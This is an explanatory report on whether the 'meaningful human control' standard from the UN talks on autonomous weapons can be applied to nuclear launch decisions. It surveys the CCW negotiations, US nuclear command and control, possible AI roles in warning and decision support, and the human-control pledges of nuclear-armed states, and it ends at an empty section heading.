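# Whether "meaningful human control", developed for autonomous weapons, fits decisions to use nuclear weapons

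## Two debates about keeping humans in control of weapons

Meaningful human control is the demand that people know enough about an attack, and have enough time and power to intervene, for the attack to count as their decision. Diplomats, lawyers and campaigners developed the idea for autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. An example would be an armed drone that searches an area and strikes whatever matches the target description in its software. Nuclear-armed states now use similar words about decisions to use nuclear weapons, although different people make those decisions, with different information and under different pressures. It is an open question whether the idea fits nuclear decisions.

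### The talks on autonomous weapons

The definition just given is common, but states have never agreed on one. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the independent Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes how governments were still arguing in 2025 over the wording, and therefore over how many weapons a future agreement would cover. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to count only weapons that perform three tasks: identifying possible targets, selecting one of them and engaging it. They feared that a looser wording would include guided missiles. Most other states thought that selecting a target already includes identifying it. Governments also disagreed about the word "lethal" in the official term, "lethal autonomous weapon systems" (LAWS). Most wanted to drop it, because it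 could exclude weapons that only injure people or damage property.

These discussions take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. "Conventional" here excludes nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. States adopted the treaty in 1980, and it entered into force in December 1983. As the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots explains in *The Convention on Conventional Weapons and Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2014), the general treaty has five protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon or hazard, such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A new protocol on autonomous weapons would fit that pattern, which helps explain why the discussions take place there.

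In November 2013 the treaty's members agreed to take up the subject, and they held a first meeting of experts in Geneva from 13 to 16 May 2014. According to the UN disarmament office's *2014 Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the meeting was informal, and the chair was to report on it under his own responsibility. It was the first time states had examined the matter together, and UN Geneva's *United Nations Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Concludes* (2014) reports that attendance broke previous records.

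Several worries had brought them there. SIPRI's account of the period mentions weapons that could "self-learn" and weapons with no human involved at the moment of decision. Such weapons might unsettle relations between states. They might also make governments readier to use force, because fewer of their own soldiers would be at risk. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and to take precautions before and during an attack. Another worry was whether a machine could do any of this, and who would be answerable if it failed. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large grouping of mostly developing countries, raised ethical, legal, moral, technical and security questions in an October 2014 statement that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots reproduced.

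Since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts has led the work. After years without agreement on whether new rules are necessary, states decided on 21 November 2026 to open a path towards an international agreement (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026). Most favour a legally binding text, while the United States and Russia are among those holding back. In its statement *Autonomous weapons* (2026), issued three days earlier, the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to act at once to preserve "meaningful human control". The phrase is still in use, though it now competes with others. The talks have also produced a much more detailed account of what such control requires.

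A simpler vocabulary has spread alongside "meaningful human control". It describes a person's place in a loop that runs from spotting a target to attacking it. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) bases its definition on one the US Department of Defense adopted in 2012. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon can engage a target only after an operator has selected it and authorized the attack. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon engages targets by itself, but a supervisor can step in and stop it. With the human *out* of the loop, the weapon operates without an operator's authorization or a supervisor who can stop it.

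A gun that protects a ship from incoming missiles might fire only when a sailor approves each shot, or it might fire automatically while a sailor watches, ready to switch it off. The same gun could work both ways, so the terms describe how people use a machine as much as how engineers built it. They also leave out whether the sailor has accurate information and enough time to decide. A sailor who approves every shot is in the loop even if the display is wrong and there are two seconds to look at it.

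### How a state decides to use nuclear weapons

The best public descriptions of a decision to use nuclear weapons concern the United States, and they cover the response to an incoming missile attack in the most detail.

Warning of a missile attack starts with satellites, which detect the heat of rocket engines within minutes of liftoff. Ground-based radars then track the missiles, and computers raise an alert if the signals exceed preset thresholds. US practice calls for confirmation from two independent sources that rely on different physical principles, typically infrared satellites and radar. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) calls this "dual phenomenology". The reasoning is that a fault or a trick of the light that causes a false reading in one kind of sensor should not cause one in the other.

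Officers in command centres then check the alert against other sensors and intelligence and try to judge whether the attack is real, where it is heading and how large it is. If they take it seriously, they bring in the country's leaders. In the account of the Congressional Research Service, which prepares briefings for the US Congress, the president joins an emergency call with the defense secretary and the most senior military officers, who describe the apparent attack and explain the options. A military aide who is always close by carries a case, the "football", which reportedly holds a book of prepared war plans. The president can pick one of these or, if time allows, ask the military for an alternative.

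The US president can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's agreement. Advisers may object, but neither they nor Congress nor the military can overrule the order. To prove that the order is genuine, the president reads out codes from a card known as the "biscuit". The order then goes to the Pentagon and US Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces. They send it as coded messages to crews in missile silos, bombers and submarines, who carry it out.

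The president could launch before the incoming warheads land, which is called launch under attack or launch on warning, but is not obliged to. Submarines at sea might well survive a first strike and could retaliate afterwards, so the president could wait. The United States has also never promised not to use nuclear weapons first. In a first-use decision, there might be no missile alert, and the president would be relying on intelligence reports and the course of a war already under way.

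Countries differ in who can order the use of nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes the United States and Russia as having vast, decades-old systems under a single decision-maker. In India, a political council chaired by the prime minister has the authority to order nuclear use, and an executive council supports it. Pakistan also has a collective body under its prime minister. Even so, every nuclear-armed country seems to have some version of the steps above (information, assessment, consultation, decision, order, execution).

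### Where artificial intelligence comes in

The people and systems that make all this possible are called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. They include radars and satellites, command posts, the radio links and aircraft that relay orders, and the staff and procedures that make them work together. By some estimates, the US version has about 250 systems. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026), a primer from the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology, lists the five functions the Pentagon assigns to NC3: monitoring the situation, planning, decision-making, directing forces and managing them.

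They also explain the "always/never" requirement. The system must always allow a president's order to go through, even after an attack has destroyed part of the network, and it must never allow a launch that the president has not ordered. These requirements are in tension because anything that makes launching quicker and more certain tends to make mistakes harder to catch.

Automation in NC3 dates to the cold war, when the Soviet Union and the United States began to use what engineers now call rule-based AI (SIPRI 2024). This software follows instructions written by its developers, so they can trace its behaviour. Machine learning, the newer kind of AI, finds statistical patterns in large datasets. It can handle a wider range of tasks, but it is often hard to tell why it gave a particular answer. Researchers usually discuss AI in NC3 under three headings.

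Missile warning is the oldest use of automation in nuclear command and control. Rule-based software already identifies missile launches, calculates their trajectories and passes the results to human operators to confirm. Machine learning could combine data from many more sensors, separate real warheads from decoys and detect changes in an adversary's behaviour. Its supporters hope it would reduce false alarms and help confirm real launches faster.

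Decision-support software turns such data into information a leader can use. Saltini and colleagues describe existing programs that estimate where and when each missile will land, track which forces are ready, lay out options with their consequences, and write the launch message once a human has decided. More advanced systems might recommend a course of action.

The last of the three uses is targeting. Automation has long helped crews retarget missiles quickly and guide them in flight. With "adaptive" targeting, AI would also keep generating and re-ranking strike options as new intelligence arrived. Saltini and colleagues expect this to matter less than the other two uses. They also think AI could help with communications by routing messages through a network under attack.

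Outsiders do not know how much of the newer technology is already in place. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told Congress in 2025 that AI would be central to modernizing NC3, and that humans would keep the final say. Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that integration of cutting-edge AI has begun. Part of their evidence is that OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with US nuclear weapons laboratories and the agency that oversees them. That evidence is thin, since a model can be tested in a laboratory without being used in a warning centre. Cotton's testimony is better evidence, but only of intentions. Saltini and colleagues acknowledge that much of the subject is classified and that they have had to infer a good deal.

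Every use on this list leaves the launch decision to a human. Some uses come before the decision and affect what a leader sees and which options are available, while others help carry it out afterward.

### One vocabulary for both

When governments began to discuss AI and nuclear weapons, they could draw on language from the talks on autonomous weapons. Cortino and Murphy link the growing popularity of "human in the loop" to the arrival of autonomous weapon platforms. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) concludes that discussions outside the nuclear field, especially the talks on autonomous weapons, have shaped the nuclear debate over human control. Pakistan has used the same phrase as those talks, telling the UN that it supports "meaningful human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons. All five nuclear powers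 that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes have made some pledge of human control.

One practical reason to borrow from the debate on autonomous weapons is that states have spent more than a decade working out what human control of a weapon involves, and nobody has done comparable work for nuclear forces. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, found no governance framework devoted to AI in nuclear weapons. They thought states could adapt measures meant for military AI in general, but that applying them would not be straightforward. Another reason is that most US nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems serve both conventional and nuclear missions, so a tool the military buys for conventional warfare may end up informing a nuclear decision.

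But the same words can mean different things in the two debates. In the autonomous weapons talks, people fear a weapon that chooses its own victims, and the human in the loop is whoever approves the target. A nuclear missile normally flies to a target that planners chose beforehand, and the human in the loop is a head of government. If that person gives the order, the pledge is kept, no matter how much software shaped the information behind the order. It therefore makes sense to test each part of the conventional framework separately against a nuclear decision. Much of the published work on this comes from SIPRI and the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in Geneva.

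Four differences between nuclear and autonomous weapons decisions seem most likely to make it hard to apply meaningful human control to the nuclear ones. First, no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so there is almost no experience of how people and machines would behave. Second, a president or a small council decides on behalf of a whole country, whereas the autonomous weapons talks mostly concern commanders and operators. Third, if missiles appear to be on their way, there may be only minutes to decide. Fourth, the decision may depend above all on what warning systems report about another country's missiles, while the rules under discussion for autonomous weapons mainly cover how a weapon finds and attacks its own targets.

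## What the autonomous weapons talks require of human control

### How the phrase spread

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a small British campaign group named after the treaty article that requires states to check whether new weapons are lawful. The British government had said that its weapons would always be under human control. In a 2013 paper, Article 36 objected that the government could keep this promise even if someone only switched on a weapon and then had no say in what it attacked. The group called for meaningful human control over every individual attack.

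Heather Roff, a political scientist, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 explained the word "meaningful" in a 2016 paper. They thought nearly everyone would reject a machine that uses force with no human control at all. In their view, a person who must press a button before a weapon fires, but does so because a computer indicates a target, without understanding what is going on, is not really in control either. A user would need predictable technology, accurate information about the weapon and the situation, and a chance to intervene in time. Someone would also have to answer for the result.

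In a 2014 paper on increasingly autonomous weapons, UNIDIR researchers observed that people found the idea of "meaningful human control" appealing although nobody had defined it precisely. They also saw a practical use for it. Diplomats had been arguing about how independent a machine must be to count as autonomous, and the answer shifts whenever the technology improves. Asking what people must be able to do avoids some of that problem.

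In 2019, states in the autonomous weapons talks agreed on eleven guiding principles, which have no legal force, but they did not adopt the phrase "meaningful human control". Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, considers the most important point of agreement to be that human responsibility for decisions to use weapons "must be retained". Under the guiding principles, people and machines can interact in various ways and at various stages of a weapon's life. A government could accept all of this and still believe that careful design and testing provide enough control.

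From 2024 the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) worked on a single draft, which diplomats called the rolling text. The group's chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, revised it as the talks went on. The draft contained the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combined terms from several camps. The United States prefers "judgment", campaigners and many governments prefer "control", and the United Kingdom has long insisted that the right amount of human involvement depends on the context. According to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft rose from just over 40 at the start of a one-week session in March 2026 to more than 70 by the end.

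### Which weapons the text covers

The requirements apply only to weapons that meet the definition, which narrowed during the talks. In November 2024 the draft covered systems that can "identify and/or select" a target and engage it (Congressional Research Service, 2025). By December 2025 a weapon had to identify, select and engage a target, as India, Japan and Singapore had wanted. The group kept all three tasks in its final report, which it adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report describes a system "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" and causing loss of life, without intervention by the person operating it.

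The word "capable" widens the definition again. On the last day of the talks, the chair put on record that only a system's abilities count, not its purpose or main function. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post by the lawyer Aurel Sari on the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, points out that, read literally, the definition could therefore include sensors and software that are not weapons, because they might contribute to an attack. In a modern network, for example, one sensor may spot a target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it, and a third device may attack. Sari doubts that the governments meant this. If they did, the rules would cover some of the systems that supply the information guiding a weapon, and most of the software in nuclear command and control is of that kind.

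According to a United Nations transcript of the meeting, the chair also explained how specific a human's choice of target must be. A weapon still counts as autonomous if people give it a category of targets and let it pick objects within that category, but apparently not if people have identified a particular group, such as one military formation. By that reasoning, a nuclear missile aimed at coordinates that planners chose would fall outside the definition, even if the treaty covered nuclear weapons.

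### The requirements

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its draft of 18 December, sets out the requirements in detail. Its central sentence begins "Context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed", and the stated aim is that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. The draft then lists measures that states "should" take, but uses "must" or "prohibited" elsewhere.

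People have to know enough about the weapon and the place where they will use it to foresee what it will do there. The draft would prohibit using an autonomous weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law of armed conflict requires. To build this knowledge, states should test weapons in realistic simulations, teach commanders and operators what the software can and cannot do, and give them displays they can understand. They should also guard against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgment. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) calls this working understanding of a system a key component of meaningful human control.

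The draft also mentions limits on the operation itself, covering the types of target, the duration, the geographical area and the number of attacks that the weapon may carry out on its own. It calls for a defined perimeter and for restricting use to military objects. These limits partly make up for what the user does not know. A soldier firing a rifle usually sees the target and chooses when to fire, but the user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike or when. This uncertainty grows the longer the weapon flies and the farther it travels.

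The draft also calls for a way to deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" a mechanism for it to destroy or disable itself. Without human intervention, the system may not significantly change the terms of its mission, for example by learning new kinds of target while in flight. Widening the search area would therefore take a new human decision.

Finally, the weapon must operate under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and gives due regard to ethical considerations. This matters because many people contribute to an attack, including the engineer who trained the software, the officer who drew the search area and the operator who watched the screen, and each could blame the others or the machine. Under the draft, responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines", and states must have ways to investigate incidents that may have broken the law.

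Much the same requirements appear in the UN Secretary-General's 2024 report on autonomous weapons (A/79/88), which draws together what governments told him. They also overlap with a 2020 study by SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which sorted control measures into three kinds:

- controls on the weapon's parameters, such as its permitted targets, its area and time of operation, and any self-destruct mechanism
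- controls on the environment, such as using the weapon only where there are no civilians, or keeping people out of the area
- controls through human–machine interaction, such as supervising the weapon and being able to stop it

The researchers thought commanders would usually have to combine the three kinds of control, in proportions that depend on the situation.

### A worked example: a munition that hunts radars

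Suppose a commander launches a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a built-in warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. This one reacts only to radar emitters and is allowed to search an area of 10 by 10 kilometres for 30 minutes. An operator can call off an attack over a radio link. The search area and time are assumed, but Israel's Harpy, which dates from around 1990, is a real radar-hunting weapon of this general type.

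Under the limit on targets, trucks and people cannot set off an attack because they do not give off radar signals, but plenty of civilian equipment does. Suppose the box contains three air-defence radars and one weather radar. If the munition attacks any radar and is equally likely to find each of the four first, there is a 25 per cent chance that it destroys the weather radar. Programming it to attack only radars whose signals match those of known air-defence radars would help, if its signal library is accurate. Even then, the limit controls only what the munition aims at, so a technician standing next to an air-defence radar is in as much danger as before.

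A stricter rule would limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, warships and military radars. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) recommends this because such objects are unlikely to become civilian between launch and strike. The paper contrasts them with a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. Earlier versions of the rolling text included such a restriction, but it was gone by the summer of 2026.

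At 150 kilometres an hour, the munition can fly 75 kilometres in half an hour. Without the area limit, it could reach any point in a circle of about 17,700 square kilometres, 177 times the area of the 100-square-kilometre box. A commander's staff can check the box for hospitals, weather stations and friendly units, but they could hardly do so for the whole circle.

However, the time limit is needed because what they learn goes out of date. Suppose an unexpected radar, perhaps on a survey vehicle or a lost friendly unit, enters the box at random, on average once every five hours. The chance that at least one arrives within 30 minutes is about 10 per cent, but it would rise to about 70 per cent if the munition could stay up for six hours. By then the commander would know much less about what the weapon might hit, even though it would still work as well as it did at the start.

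A munition with one warhead can make only one attack. If the commander sends 20 into the same box, each stays within the limits on targets, area and time, but together they can make 20 attacks. The draft therefore treats the number of engagements as part of the scale of an operation.

Suppose a munition transmits its chosen target 20 seconds before impact, the radio signals take two seconds for the round trip, and the operator needs eight seconds to judge the picture. One attack leaves ten seconds to spare. If two munitions transmit at the same moment, the operator can deal with them in turn and finish after 18 seconds. A third would take until second 26, after it has struck, so the operator is on the loop for all three attacks but can prevent only two.

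The enemy may also jam the link, so the designers must decide in advance whether a munition that loses contact will break off or carry on. Because it says "and/or", the December draft seems to permit a weapon with no abort link, as long as it destroys itself after the 30 minutes. Self-destruction protects people who might come across the weapon later, but not those in the box during the half hour.

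All these settings might be acceptable over an empty desert. Over a port, the same munition with the same settings could detect dozens of merchant ships with their navigation radars on. The commander could choose another place or wait until the ships had left, and either would be a control on the environment. The term "context-appropriate" is meant to capture this difference between the two places. The port requires tighter limits, closer supervision or a different weapon.

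### Arguments about judgment and control

Since 2012, US policy has required that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". The policy, Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023, also requires senior officials to review many such weapons before development and again before the military fields them. In a 2018 paper for the talks, the US delegation argued that "control" was the wrong thing to ask for. An operator might control every function of a weapon and still approve its suggestions by reflex, with hardly any judgment. A commander might also exercise a great deal of judgment in planning an attack and then leave the last stage to a guidance system that is more accurate than any human.

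The American operator who approves strikes by reflex closely resembles Roff and Moyes's button-presser. The US and campaigners agree that this person's approval is worth little, but they disagree about the remedy. The US accepts that judgment exercised before launch can be enough in some circumstances, while campaigners want people to keep knowledge of, and power over, each attack. In the radar example, a well-chosen box might satisfy the Pentagon even without the abort link.

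The directive may soon change. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, summarizes a Washington Post report that in June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its policy on autonomous weapons within 90 days. The new version had not appeared by late September. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours a modest revision of the definitions and complains that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

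Britain stands between the American position and the campaigners'. In 2022 its defence ministry said it opposed weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" throughout their life cycle. It has resisted setting a fixed level of control, because a ship defending itself against missiles in open water needs a different level from a drone over a city. The example of the port supports this view. But whoever uses the weapon usually also judges the context, and may have strong reasons to decide that little control is appropriate.

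In written submissions over several years, Russia has objected that "meaningful human control" and similar terms have no basis in law and politicize the talks. However, at a meeting in September 2026, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Russian delegate described human control itself as an important means of complying with the law of armed conflict. The delegate wanted states to decide its forms and methods for themselves, and saw no convincing case for new restrictions. On that view, a government could declare its own arrangements sufficient, and nobody would have a standard for disputing the claim.

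Those who reject the charge of vagueness usually reply that the list of measures gives the phrase its content. The ICRC valued the July 2026 draft for this reason and urged states to keep its "current level of detail". A commander who must limit targets, area and duration, and keep some means of stopping the weapon, knows fairly well what to do whichever phrase heads the list, and lawyers can check whether the commander did it.

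This only partly answers Russia's objection, because the measures specify what to limit but not how far. In the December draft, effects must be "adequately" anticipated, deactivation must be "timely", and the system may not "significantly" change its mission. The draft sets no maximum number of minutes or square kilometres, so the 30 minutes in the example could equally have been three hours. But the law of armed conflict already depends on words like these. No treaty puts a figure on the "excessive" civilian harm that makes an attack unlawful. Armed forces give the word a working meaning through manuals, training, legal advice and the study of past attacks. They could do the same for "adequately", provided they use autonomous weapons often enough to learn from the results.

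### Last-minute changes and the November decision

The experts' group was due to finish its work in the first week of September 2026. Three days before the end, Human Rights Watch asked states to adopt the draft as it stood or strengthen it. Its statement, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), singled out paragraph 36, which contained the measures on human control. These were broadly the same as in the December draft: a responsible chain of command, limits on the operation, a rule that only a human can change the targets and the mission, and a means of deactivating the weapon.

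Human Rights Watch also wanted the word "human" to apply to both "judgment" and "control". By the last day, the chair and delegates were working with the phrase "control and human judgment", in which "human" applies only to "judgment". A government could argue from this wording that software may supply the control as long as a person supplies the judgment, though perhaps none will.

Larger changes came in the final 15 hours, when American and Russian diplomats rewrote much of the text, according to the Washington Post report that Yu summarizes. Each country brought about ten legal experts, nearly twice as many people as other delegations, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up. The negotiators removed the requirement that weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner, as well as provisions on ethical considerations and on human review before an attack on military targets that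 AI has selected. The Post relied on anonymous sources, but Austria's representative said openly the following week that a few delegations had introduced "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute, and that important paragraphs were gone.

The December draft left out the wording on predictability, and according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, participants at a January consultation asked for it to be restored. The July draft included it, along with requirements that people be able to trace and explain what a system does. The wording on predictability was removed again in September.

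The loss of human review would matter most where software proposes targets faster than people can examine them. According to the same Post report, the US military used Anthropic's chatbot to identify about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. Many officers may have been checking them in parallel, and a chatbot that suggests targets is not an autonomous weapon, but the figure gives an idea of how much work a duty of review would create.

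The final report kept a requirement of control and human judgment. The chair told other diplomats when presenting it that it specified how people exercise that control and what measures are relevant. The report evidently also kept a rule on mission parameters, because Türkiye put its interpretation of one on record. Türkiye said that a weapon may still act by itself within parameters that a human has authorized, for example to navigate or protect itself. It added that the phrase creates no legal standard beyond existing law and does not demand constant, direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) expresses regret that the report does not reflect all the progress made in the talks, but calls it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

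The treaty's members met in Geneva in November to decide whether such negotiations should begin. Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules on a short timetable, and seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led a push to negotiate a treaty within a year. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. Some formal meetings had to be cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and diplomats spent much of the last night arguing over a few words.

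The conference ended before dawn on 21 November with an agreement to develop new rules within two years. States agreed "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relies on Guardian reporting. They left open whether it will be legally binding. The conference's Swiss chair called the deal a significant achievement, while a diplomat from a country that wants new law called it "disappointing but could have been much worse". Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames American and Russian opposition for the result.

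In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026 that would prohibit weapons that operate without human control or oversight and cannot comply with the law of armed conflict, according to UNODA's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. States have missed that deadline. Existing law still applies to autonomous weapons, but more specific measures, such as limits on the area and duration of their use, remain proposals, and any of the convention's 128 parties can block their adoption. Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be ready to consider a new process outside the convention.

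## What nuclear-armed states have promised about human control

No treaty limits the use of AI in nuclear forces, but seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made political statements about human control, in strategies, speeches, working papers and one joint announcement. The Arms Control Association has collected these statements, and its list contains nothing from Israel or North Korea.

### How the pledges came about

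In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body created by Congress, recommended that the United States publicly state that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and that it seek the same commitment from Russia and China. According to *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026), the commission regarded human-only authorization as existing US policy. It hoped that stating the policy publicly would help prevent an AI system with the power to authorize a launch from starting an unintended nuclear war.

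In June 2022, Britain promised in its defence AI strategy to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons, however it used AI in its strategic systems. That August, Britain, France and the United States submitted a joint working paper to the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In it, they promised to keep humans in control of, and involved in, all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In October, the Biden administration used nearly the same words in its Nuclear Posture Review, which sets out US nuclear policy.

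The joint paper also makes a commitment that gets much less attention. According to Su and colleagues, the three governments described policies that give leaders "sufficient time" to gather information and weigh their options in a crisis. The passage does not mention AI, but it is closer to what Roff and Moyes asked for in autonomous weapons than the sentence on human control is, because it concerns the conditions under which a person decides.

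Other countries took up the wording in September 2024 at a summit in South Korea on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The summit's Blueprint for Action repeats the sentence from the joint paper and calls such control "especially crucial". Sixty-three countries endorsed the Blueprint, including France, Pakistan, Britain and the United States. China attended but did not endorse it, and neither did India.

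US officials had been urging China and Russia to make a similar promise. The US and Chinese governments held talks on AI in May 2024. The US officials partly succeeded on 16 November, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The table compares the main statements. The Russian quotation comes from an unofficial machine translation, so its exact wording should not carry much weight.

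| State | Occasion | Key words | What they cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Defence AI strategy, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons" | The weapons in general |
| France, United Kingdom, United States | Joint paper for the NPT conference, August 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | The decision and the critical steps before and after it |
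| United States | Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | A human "in the loop" for all such actions | The same steps, for decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| 63 countries, four of them nuclear-armed | REAIM Blueprint, September 2024 | Same wording as the joint paper | Same as the joint paper |
| China, United States | Biden–Xi meeting, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
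| Pakistan | Reply to a UN resolution of December 2024 | "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | Decisions on use |
| China | Arms control white paper, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Weapons that China does not name |
| India | Conference on Disarmament, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Possibly every decision about nuclear weapons |
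| United States | Report to the NPT conference, 2026 | A human in the loop "for informing and executing" the president's decisions | Steps before and after the decision, without the phrase "all actions critical to" |
| Russia | Report to the NPT conference, 2026 | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" | The nuclear field in general |
| France | Report to the NPT conference, 2026 | Refers back to the joint paper of 2022 | Same as the joint paper |

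### What the words cover

Suppose software classifies the heat signals from what look like missile launches. Officers assess the alert, another program ranks the possible responses, and the president chooses one. Software then drafts the launch message, and crews carry out the order.

The Biden–Xi statement covers only one step in this sequence, the president's choice. A government could automate everything before and after that choice and still keep its word. The British–French–US wording covers more steps, because "informing" includes the warning, the assessment and the list of options, and "executing" includes the message and the launch. The US version also applies to ending nuclear use, so a person would have to be involved in an order to stop firing as well as in the order to start.

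However, the wording covers only "critical" actions, and no government has published a list of them. Classifying the heat signals is surely critical, since everything else depends on it. It is less clear whether ranking the options is critical too. A president with a few minutes to decide may look seriously at only the first two or three, which gives the program that ranks them considerable influence. Yet a government could describe the same program as a convenience for the staff and not count it as critical.

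It is also unclear what a human must do at each step. An officer who glances at a screen before an alert goes to the next desk is involved but controls very little. The joint paper asks for control as well as involvement, so a glance should not be enough. Perhaps the officer would need the power to reject the alert, or enough independent information to justify rejecting it. Su and colleagues note that the Blueprint leaves "human control and involvement" open to interpretation. They add that a common definition would be hard to write because nuclear-armed states authorize nuclear use in different ways and disclose different amounts about how they do it.

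The question matters in practice because the US military already relies on AI to process information. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech published by the Arms Control Association, the group's director, Daryl Kimball, quotes the head of US Strategic Command as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning are "now integral" to the command's mission. They help it analyse and interpret large streams of data. The command has duties besides nuclear operations, so the remark does not establish that AI interprets missile warnings. If AI did interpret them, the United States could still say that a human was in the loop for informing the president, provided an officer passed on the result. Kimball worries that faster processing may weaken human oversight of both the decision and the plans behind it.

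The American wording has become shorter. In 2022 the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. In its 2026 report to the NPT conference, the Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop "for informing and executing" them. Both promises apply "in all cases", but read strictly, the older one requires a human at every critical step, while one human somewhere in the process might satisfy the newer one. The Arms Control Association treats the report as a reaffirmation of the old policy, and the administration may simply have wanted a shorter sentence. But it published no nuclear posture review in 2025, so it has no more detailed document that could settle the point.

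China's wording has changed more. In a 2021 position paper, it said that "relevant weapon systems" must be under human control and that humans should be able to suspend them at any time. Its 2024 statement with Biden named nuclear weapons. Its November 2025 white paper went back to "relevant weapons systems", and the official English translation introduced a new term, "human primacy". "Relevant weapons systems" could well include nuclear weapons, but China decides which systems are relevant. Saalman sees the change in wording as a sign that China's position is ambiguous and may change again.

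The white paper also describes human control as a way to prevent "unauthorized actions". These would include a missile launching without an order, but not a leader ordering a launch because a warning system mistook something harmless for an attack, since that order would be authorized.

India's pledge has been reported in two versions. According to the Arms Control Association, Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" would remain under human control. Ballawar (2026), in *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, dates the speech to 24 February and quotes Misri as saying that humans would take "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Only the first version would cover a decision to put forces on alert or move warheads out of storage.

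Russia's 2026 report describes how Russia already runs its nuclear forces, with strict oversight by its highest military and political leaders. According to the report, human involvement and judgment have a decisive role, which still allows machines to have other roles. Russia opposes "meaningful human control" in the autonomous weapons talks, arguing that the law does not define it, but "decisive role" is no better defined.

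Pakistan is the only nuclear-armed state on the Arms Control Association's list to have adopted the full phrase "meaningful human control" for nuclear weapons. The other pledges on the list omit "meaningful". Pakistan told the UN that some states had already committed themselves to such control and that all nuclear-weapon states should do so. It may have assumed that "human control" means the same thing, but campaigners in the autonomous weapons debate added "meaningful" because they thought the two phrases differed.

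### "Control" for nuclear weapons, "judgment" for conventional ones

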